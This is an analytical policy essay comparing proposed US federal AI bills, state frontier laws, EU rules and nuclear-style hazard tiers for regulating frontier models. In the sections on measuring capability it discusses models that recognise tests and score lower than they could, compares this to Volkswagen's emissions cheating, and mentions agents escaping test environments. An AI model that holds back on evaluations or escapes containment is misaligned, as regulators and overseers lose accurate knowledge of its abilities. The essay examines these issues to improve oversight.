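| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models | Meet government safety standards, including possible limits on the pace of development | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block release; developers liable for unintended actions that harm others |
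| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Obtain approval before release | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report publicly on the model and on incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Anthropic's draft. Because a large developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a company that had spent $2 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework.

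*The FRONTIER Act*, the bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office, counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training towards its threshold, so a company couldn't stay below it by relabelling its research. The bill requires a licensed organisation to assess whether the safeguards of "very large" developers, its top tier, achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", whereas Illinois's audits mainly check whether a company follows its own rules. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these organisations. The bill's weakness is that it sets no binding federal safety standards, so two assessors could disagree about the same safeguards while both acting properly.

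Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, the NSA would review AI models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The listed dangers don't include loss of control. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The bill's deadline protects developers from an endless review, but it would also let models through if an understaffed agency fell behind.

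Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her framework on 7 October. It covers a wider range of dangers, including agents that escape a secure test environment, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She also wants a direct line to China, like the Cold War "red phone", for serious AI incidents.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these requirements could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. The draft's main problem, they write, is that the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

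Several other bills would add tests or controls. Sen. Warner's office (2026) has published bill text on testing frontier models before public release. Warner and two other Democrats also introduced an AI risk management and security bill before the elections, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Gottheimer and Lawler have announced a bill that would have NIST develop ways to discover and control AI agents.

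The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced in response to the Hugging Face attack, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore not cover the research model behind most of the attack, which had no outside users and was being tested. Reviews that start only before public release would miss that model too. The hazard-scale framework and the SAFE AI Act come closest to covering it, because both would put government staff inside the company.

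### The June order and the September accord

The federal government already examines some models before release, officially with the developers' agreement. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to set up a framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Treasury helps lead work on both the benchmark and the framework.

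The benchmark is a government-set capability threshold, which none of the three state laws has, but it measures only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall below the threshold. The review is also partly about defending other systems. In Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, says the government could use the 30 days to find vulnerabilities in electricity grids and public hospitals. He credits the companies for agreeing to the idea.

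*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Semafor's *View* compares the decision to a secret safety test for cars, but suggests that there is not much of a test to hide yet and that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities may be worth keeping private. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the levels and what each one requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its material categories but keeps details of its assumed attackers classified.

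Companies may also find it harder to refuse the review than the order implies. Hashim and colleagues write that the administration's current approach in effect requires approval before release. If so, the United States has a form of licensing without published criteria or a clear right of appeal.

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes it easier to see which companies have kept their promise, but the accord has no legal force, so the government can't use it to fine a company that misses the deadline.

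These proposals would give much of the technical work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre within NIST. CAISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Compulsory testing would also need many more people. Assigning eight examiners to each of ten companies would take 80 specialists, more than twice the 36 staff in the EU's evaluation unit, and the government would have to compete with those same companies to hire them.

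### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The government has already restricted particular models without any of these bills. When announcing the AI Kill Switch Act in July, its sponsors said the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because their cyber abilities were so advanced, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. This second-hand account doesn't establish what the department ordered, how long the restriction lasted or what Anthropic had to change.

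Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. They are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and they can also restrict what a company shares with foreign nationals inside the United States. They don't specify which safeguards a developer needs, and they don't address misuse by Americans. The episode weakens one argument against the bills, that they would give officials a new power over AI companies. Officials appear to have such a power already, with fewer protections against its misuse than Anthropic's draft would provide.

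### Replacing state laws or adding to them

In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt (override with federal law) state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would move these laws to the federal level, according to Trahan's office, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

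Other proposals offered stronger federal powers in exchange for overriding state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but the company accepts that following federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under other state laws.

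Supporters of preemption usually argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and shouldn't have to satisfy 50 legislatures. That would be a serious problem if the states disagreed, but the three existing frontier laws share most of their text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress could displace state law before the federal system can function. For example, Illinois's mandatory audits start in 2028. If Congress overrode them in 2027 and federal assessors took three years to train, nobody would audit the companies in the meantime.

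Opinion in Congress has moved towards a federal floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further. ARI, Consumer Reports and other groups asked for one in a letter to senators on 16 September (ARI (2026)). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only weaker state laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would preempt stronger state laws. A floor seems clearly better while federal rules remain untested, and Congress can unify the rules later if state laws diverge.

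### Can officials write standards that nobody has yet?

The Institute for Security and Technology also objects that there are no agreed methods for testing for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even for chemical, biological and cyber abilities, and no system of certified assessors. The plan it criticises would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies CAISI would assess.

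This is the most serious objection to the hazard scale, because six months is too short to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. But agencies could publish provisional levels without perfect methods, starting with concrete tests, such as hacking challenges that take an expert a full day, and correcting the thresholds as evidence comes in. Nuclear regulators made such a correction when they more than quadrupled a plutonium threshold. Waiting for better tests would leave these decisions to companies, which already make them with the same imperfect tests.

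The reply works less well for loss of control, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. For that danger, the scale should probably rely on abilities that are harder to hide, such as skill at hacking or AI research, and treat good behaviour as weaker evidence.

### A government with its own interests

Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects governments to take control of frontier AI because the security risks are real. In *Locked Down* he warns that trusting this process blindly could leave control of the technology to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and he looks for security measures that also distribute power.

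There are concrete reasons for this worry. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its deals after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. The American AI Security Act would give the review of Anthropic's next model to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has a reason to value the hacking abilities it would be testing for. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia's directors reinstated the chief executive, who had resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them.

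The proposals contain several protections against political misuse. The hazard-scale framework confines examiners to national security, although almost anything about a frontier model can be described as a national security matter. The NSA's review would have a fixed limit. Anthropic's draft is the most protective, because only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to go through a judge. The draft is probably too protective, because the department could act only if it foresaw a catastrophe, and Baker Botts notes that no incident reported so far has done harm on the scale the draft requires.

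A better arrangement would let the department stop a model at once but require it to give its reasons to a judge within, say, seven days. Officials could then respond to an attack without waiting for a hearing, and a mistaken order would delay the company by a week.

### The cost of a 30-day wait

Trump's main objection is that regulation would slow American companies in a race with China. In September he wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Under the American AI Security Act, a developer that released four major models a year would spend 120 days waiting for the NSA, or 240 if every review took the full 60 days. Delays that long would be a real disadvantage in a close race.

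But the company could keep training its next model and preparing its business during the review. If China is about six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, one delay of 30 or 60 days wouldn't end the American lead. Every covered American competitor would also face the same wait. The larger risk is that an understaffed agency would review models slowly, as happened with security plans for chemical plants. Congress could reduce that risk by funding the reviewers before the requirement takes effect.

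The burden on small firms depends on what triggers the requirements. Revenue and spending tests exempt most of them, while a hazard scale would cover any firm whose model reached a dangerous level. Covering a small firm is fair if its model really is dangerous, but the firm would need to know that the requirements would apply before it spent its money on a model it couldn't afford to protect.

### The votes after November

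The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted in favour, that would still require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

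In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that 60 Senate votes are probably within reach, but that overriding a veto would be very hard at today's level of concern. Some Republicans want a law. Senator Ted Cruz, who now chairs the Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Senator Bernie Sanders believes even Trump may be persuadable. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

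Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. Obernolte said in September that his package could be ready for a floor vote in December, but he hasn't signed on to Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. As of early December, Representative Celeste Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

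In the new Congress, Democrats will also have to settle which committees write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, but some incoming chairs oppose a similar panel in the House because it would take work from their own committees. Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would make her framework more influential than its lack of detail suggests.

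Narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Wiblin expects broad support for a requirement to protect model weights from Chinese theft, and sees signs of such support for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and shutdown powers. Congress could attach some of these measures to must-pass bills. Requirements to secure weights and report their theft would be particularly useful because the state laws are weak on both.

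The president can order agencies to develop a hazard scale without waiting for these votes, as he did with the classified cyber benchmark. A voluntary scale could become binding if Congress later passed a law. Starting early would save a lot of time, because if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until December 2028.

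## Three models under every regime: where the cases agree and differ

Suppose three general-purpose models are on sale in Europe and the United States. Model A is a companion chatbot with 60 million users that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Model B took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, comes from a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, and is very good at cyberattacks. Model C is just as good at cyberattacks, but it took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer has $50 million in revenue. None of the three developers has another model.

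The table treats every part of the New York and Illinois laws as in force, although some parts don't take effect until 2028. The last row is partly a guess, because *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a federal hazard scale without giving any levels.

| Rule and trigger | Model A | Model B | Model C | Models it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models: 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Same | Same | None, but these duties do little for safety |
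| EU, systemic risk: 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Nothing | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce severe risks; secure the weights; report serious incidents | Nothing, unless the Commission designates it | A and C |
| California, companion chatbots: type of service | Suicide-prevention protocol, disclosure that it is an AI, protections for known minors | Nothing | Nothing | B and C |
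| California, New York and Illinois, frontier models: 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Nothing | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports; registration in New York and Illinois; yearly audit in Illinois | Nothing | A and C |
| Federal hazard scale: assessed danger | Probably nothing | Safeguards for a high cyber level | Same as B | A |

Model C could do the same damage as Model B, but its developer has to do little more than write some documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission could designate Model C, but only if someone noticed it first. Many companies could afford to build a model like C. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the final training run costs about $1.7 million for C and $111 million for B. C's run costs less than two weeks of its developer's revenue.

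Only the hazard scale treats B and C alike. But the proposal would place examiners only in companies that develop the most advanced models, so C's developer might face strict requirements with nobody on site to check compliance. The scale covers only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it would miss A, a companion chatbot that gives a depressed teenager bad advice. A would face the heaviest duties of the EU's Digital Services Act only if it counted as an online platform or search engine and at least 45 million of its 60 million users were in the EU.

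Covering all three models requires at least two triggers, the type of service for A and tested ability for C. Tested ability would also cover B, but a compute trigger can cover it before training ends.

### Why compute predicts capability less well over time

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be inaccurate. Model C is far more capable than its compute suggests, and Model A may harm more people than its capability suggests because so many people use it.

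B took about 67 times as much compute as C. If better algorithms and training data halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, that gap closes in about six years, or three if they halve it every six months. C's developer could close it sooner by training on B's answers, and C's total would normally leave out the compute used to train B. The developer could also concentrate on hacking and accept a model that is mediocre at everything else. After training, it could give the model better tools or more time to work on each problem, neither of which would add to the training total. As developers get more of their progress from methods like these and less from scale, models with the same FLOP figure will differ more and more in what they can do.

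A regulator could lower the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but that would also cover A and many harmless models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a more precise approach. Once regulators know of a dangerous system, they can work out which training runs are likely to produce the same ability, even in models that are not state of the art. After B appeared, for example, a regulator could require notice of any run above 10^24 FLOP that relies heavily on hacking exercises or on the answers of a model like B. This would cover C but not A. But the regulator would need honest reports about training data, which are probably harder to check than the number of chips.

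Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their definition of frontier AI, even dangerous ones such as a model that designs toxic molecules, because they think more targeted laws should cover them. A developer might therefore also avoid a frontier law by making C too specialised to count as general-purpose.

### Weighing plutonium and testing a model

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, and 50 grams can decide between two categories. Testers have to infer a model's hacking skill from its results on a set of tasks, which is much less precise. The extra test that OpenAI built for Astra's hacking ability in 2026 used 20 flaws. If a model solved 10 of 20 such tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, too wide a range to show whether it belongs in a tier that starts at 50 percent.

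The result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's full ability. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, adding tools and training the model further. Suppose C solves a difficult hacking task in 10 percent of attempts. If testers allow one attempt per task, C is far below a tier that starts at 50 percent. But an attacker who makes seven independent attempts will succeed at least once about 52 percent of the time, and can usually tell which attempt worked.

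Weak prompting can affect trials with people too. In the 2026 laboratory trial, beginners using chatbots had a 5.2 percent success rate, which partly reflects what beginners know to ask. A regulator who treated that rate as the limit of how much the models could help anyone would underestimate the models.

A model can also score too low if it recognises a test and holds back. Astra recognised tests about half the time in 2026. That doesn't mean it hid any ability, but the possible error is large. If a model normally solved 80 percent of tasks but only 20 percent when it recognised a test, and it recognised half the tests, testers would measure 50 percent rather than 80.

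Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a similar case, in which a company gamed a rule. Software in the cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas a model could learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

A test can't distinguish between models that all reach its maximum score. Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench in 2026 shows at most that its ability matched or exceeded what the test could measure. If B and C both scored 100 percent, a regulator couldn't tell from those scores whether they were equally good or B was far better. A perfect score can also overstate a model's ability if it saw some of the answers in training, as OpenAI suspected Astra had.

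Outsiders struggle to correct these errors because, according to Brundage (2026), they lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Schuett and colleagues point out that the best elicitation methods differ between models, sometimes significantly, and that the developer's own staff know most about them. The developer, which benefits from a low score, therefore employs the people best able to measure its model's capabilities.

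Outside testers would benefit from access to the developer's staff and to a version of the model without refusals. Regulators should also leave a margin, because tests often understate what a model can do. If better elicitation could plausibly add 20 percentage points to a score, safeguards meant for models that succeed 50 percent of the time should apply once a model scores 30 percent.

### Broad principles or specific rules

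If capability is this hard to measure, it isn't obvious how precise a law should be. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a specific rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a broad principle. Regulators of nuclear sites face a similar choice between prescribing measures and requiring outcomes. Rules are easier to check, but they go out of date, and companies may do only what the text requires. Principles still work when regulators don't know which behaviour is best.

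Schuett and colleagues would choose between principles and specific rules separately for each requirement. A regulator should write a specific rule only if people understand the risk well and know what reduces it. The need for legal certainty usually favours specific rules. Whether companies' interests match the public's also matters, but its implications are less clear, because a company that wants to save money can interpret a principle in its own favour or look for loopholes in a rule. Such a company needs close supervision in either case.

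| Safeguard | Suitable form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Between the two | National security experts know a lot about stopping spies, but the right controls depend on each company's systems |
| Misuse safeguards | Mostly principles, perhaps with a target for resisting attacks | The best techniques keep changing |
| Capability thresholds and tests | Principles | Testing methods are immature and differ between models |
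| Reporting | Specific rules | Regulators know roughly what information they need, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Everyday chatbot harms | Specific rules | Some useful measures are simple, and small operators need to know what to do |
| Loss of control | Principles, with specific rules for test environments | Nobody knows what would be enough for a very capable model, but engineers know how to disconnect a test from the internet |

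The first four verdicts come from Schuett and colleagues. The last two come from applying their questions to harms they didn't rate separately, and the verdict on everyday harms is the more certain one. California's rule on break reminders for minors is crude, but a start-up can follow it without hiring a lawyer.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, provided that regulators and independent experts closely oversee how developers apply them and that governments urgently build expertise. They also suggest stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. California has adopted the principles without most of the supervision. The EU is closer to the recommendation, although its evaluation unit is small. Without supervision, a broad principle is probably worse than an imperfect rule, because the company alone decides what the principle means.

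The hazard-scale proposal reverses this order, arguing that nothing else works without a common scale because regulators couldn't set requirements and examiners couldn't enforce them. This seems too strong. Financial firms in Britain have to show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business, and supervisors can enforce that without a numbered scale. An examiner at OpenAI in July 2026 wouldn't have needed a hazard level to object to a test environment that leaked. A regulator does need a common scale to ensure B and C get the same treatment. The sensible course is to send in examiners immediately and publish hazard levels first for cyberattacks, where tests are most developed.

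US nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and has moved towards principles since the 1990s. The rules had failed to prevent serious accidents such as Three Mile Island, and people also considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to go the other way and become more specific as best practice emerges. They also note that the US military developed nuclear technology, so regulators at first knew more than industry did, whereas in AI the companies know more. The nuclear example is therefore weak evidence for starting AI regulation with detailed rules.

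Their argument for principles depends on developers being able to cope with uncertainty. They had in mind a handful of companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions. B's developer may be like that, but C's is not. A company with $50 million in revenue can't easily employ a team to work out what "acceptable risk" means, so it would be better off with a rule requiring SL3 protection for any model above a certain hacking score. Small developers of dangerous models therefore need more specific requirements than large developers do, even though regulators understand the risks of their models no better.

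### Before or after the hazard exists

A laboratory generally needs permission before it obtains anthrax or plutonium, but the chemical plant programme mostly dealt with plants that already had the chemicals. AI rules can apply before or after a developer has a hazardous model, depending on what triggers them.

B's developer can calculate the model's FLOP total in advance, so the developer's duties in Europe and the three states can begin before or during training. A capability rule can't apply to C until C exists. C's training takes about 35 days on 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. By the time anyone tests the finished model, copies of the weights may have been on the company's ordinary servers for weeks.

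Anderljung and colleagues deal with this delay by defining frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has found them. They think regulators should assume this of the next generation of state-of-the-art models. The assumption covers B but not C, which is not state of the art overall and so requires the extra notice for suspicious types of training run.

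The SAFE AI Act falls between the two. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use is too late to protect the weights during training but early enough to catch some problems before employees start relying on the model. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, says developers should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use", but a rule that applied only from that point would be much weaker than the draft.

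Model A is easier to regulate. The harm starts with its first users, so the developer can have a suicide-prevention protocol ready at launch. Duties based on user numbers can follow as the app grows.

### When a tier should fall or rise

A nuclear site can drop to a lower category by shipping material away, and a chemical plant could leave its programme by getting rid of the chemical. Regulators can take a weakened strain of a pathogen off the select agent list. In each case the hazard itself is smaller. Adding a filter to C doesn't reduce the hazard itself, so C should stay in its tier.

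A model's tier could reasonably fall when the world around it changes. Hacking ability becomes less useful to attackers as software makers fix flaws and defenders get better tools, so in four years B might be no more dangerous than an ordinary model. Help with making a pathogen will probably remain dangerous for much longer, because protecting people against a disease takes longer than patching software. Regular reviews should therefore be able to lower a cyber tier, but officials should need much stronger evidence to lower a biological one.

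Unlike plutonium in a vault, a model can also become more dangerous after release, when someone finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards when they learn something significant about a model's abilities. That works while the developer controls access, but if C's developer had already published the weights, moving C to a higher tier would not affect the copies. A model just below a threshold should therefore face a stricter test before its developer publishes the weights than before the developer offers access through its own servers.

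### Who may change the tiers

US nuclear regulators normally propose changes to their rules in public and invite comments. An AI company can change its own thresholds without anyone else's consent, and it may have more than one set. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and a procedure for updating and approving the document. These four areas only partly match those in the company's Preparedness Framework. The same model can therefore have ratings on two scales, and OpenAI is responsible for revising both.

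The European Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a procedure for changing less essential parts of an EU law without passing a new one. Developers revise their own capability tiers and have to justify the changes to the AI Office. The three US states wrote their compute and revenue thresholds into statutes, so changing them generally requires another vote.

The SAFE AI Act would give federal officials more discretion. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" that can adapt as the technology changes. Utah, for example, could set extra duties for a companion chatbot like A, while federal officials set the standards for B and C.

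Schuett and colleagues would have requirements specified by a body that has the expertise, can update them quickly and shares the public's interests. Legislatures are usually the slowest to update requirements. Voluntary standards can be slow too, because many participants have to agree, and a standards body dominated by industry may prioritize low costs. This suggests that legislators should fix the purpose of each tier and, once an agency has enough experts, let it set the numbers.

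However, an agency that can raise C's tier overnight could also lower B's because the president wants it to. Lowering a tier should therefore be slower than raising one. An agency could raise a tier immediately if it published its reasons, but lower one only after publishing the evidence and inviting comments. The Energy Department could probably have loosened its plutonium threshold under this procedure, because the change drew on newer radiation data. If the same procedure had applied to company thresholds, Anthropic would have had to wait for outside comments before it redefined its threshold for automated research in July 2026.
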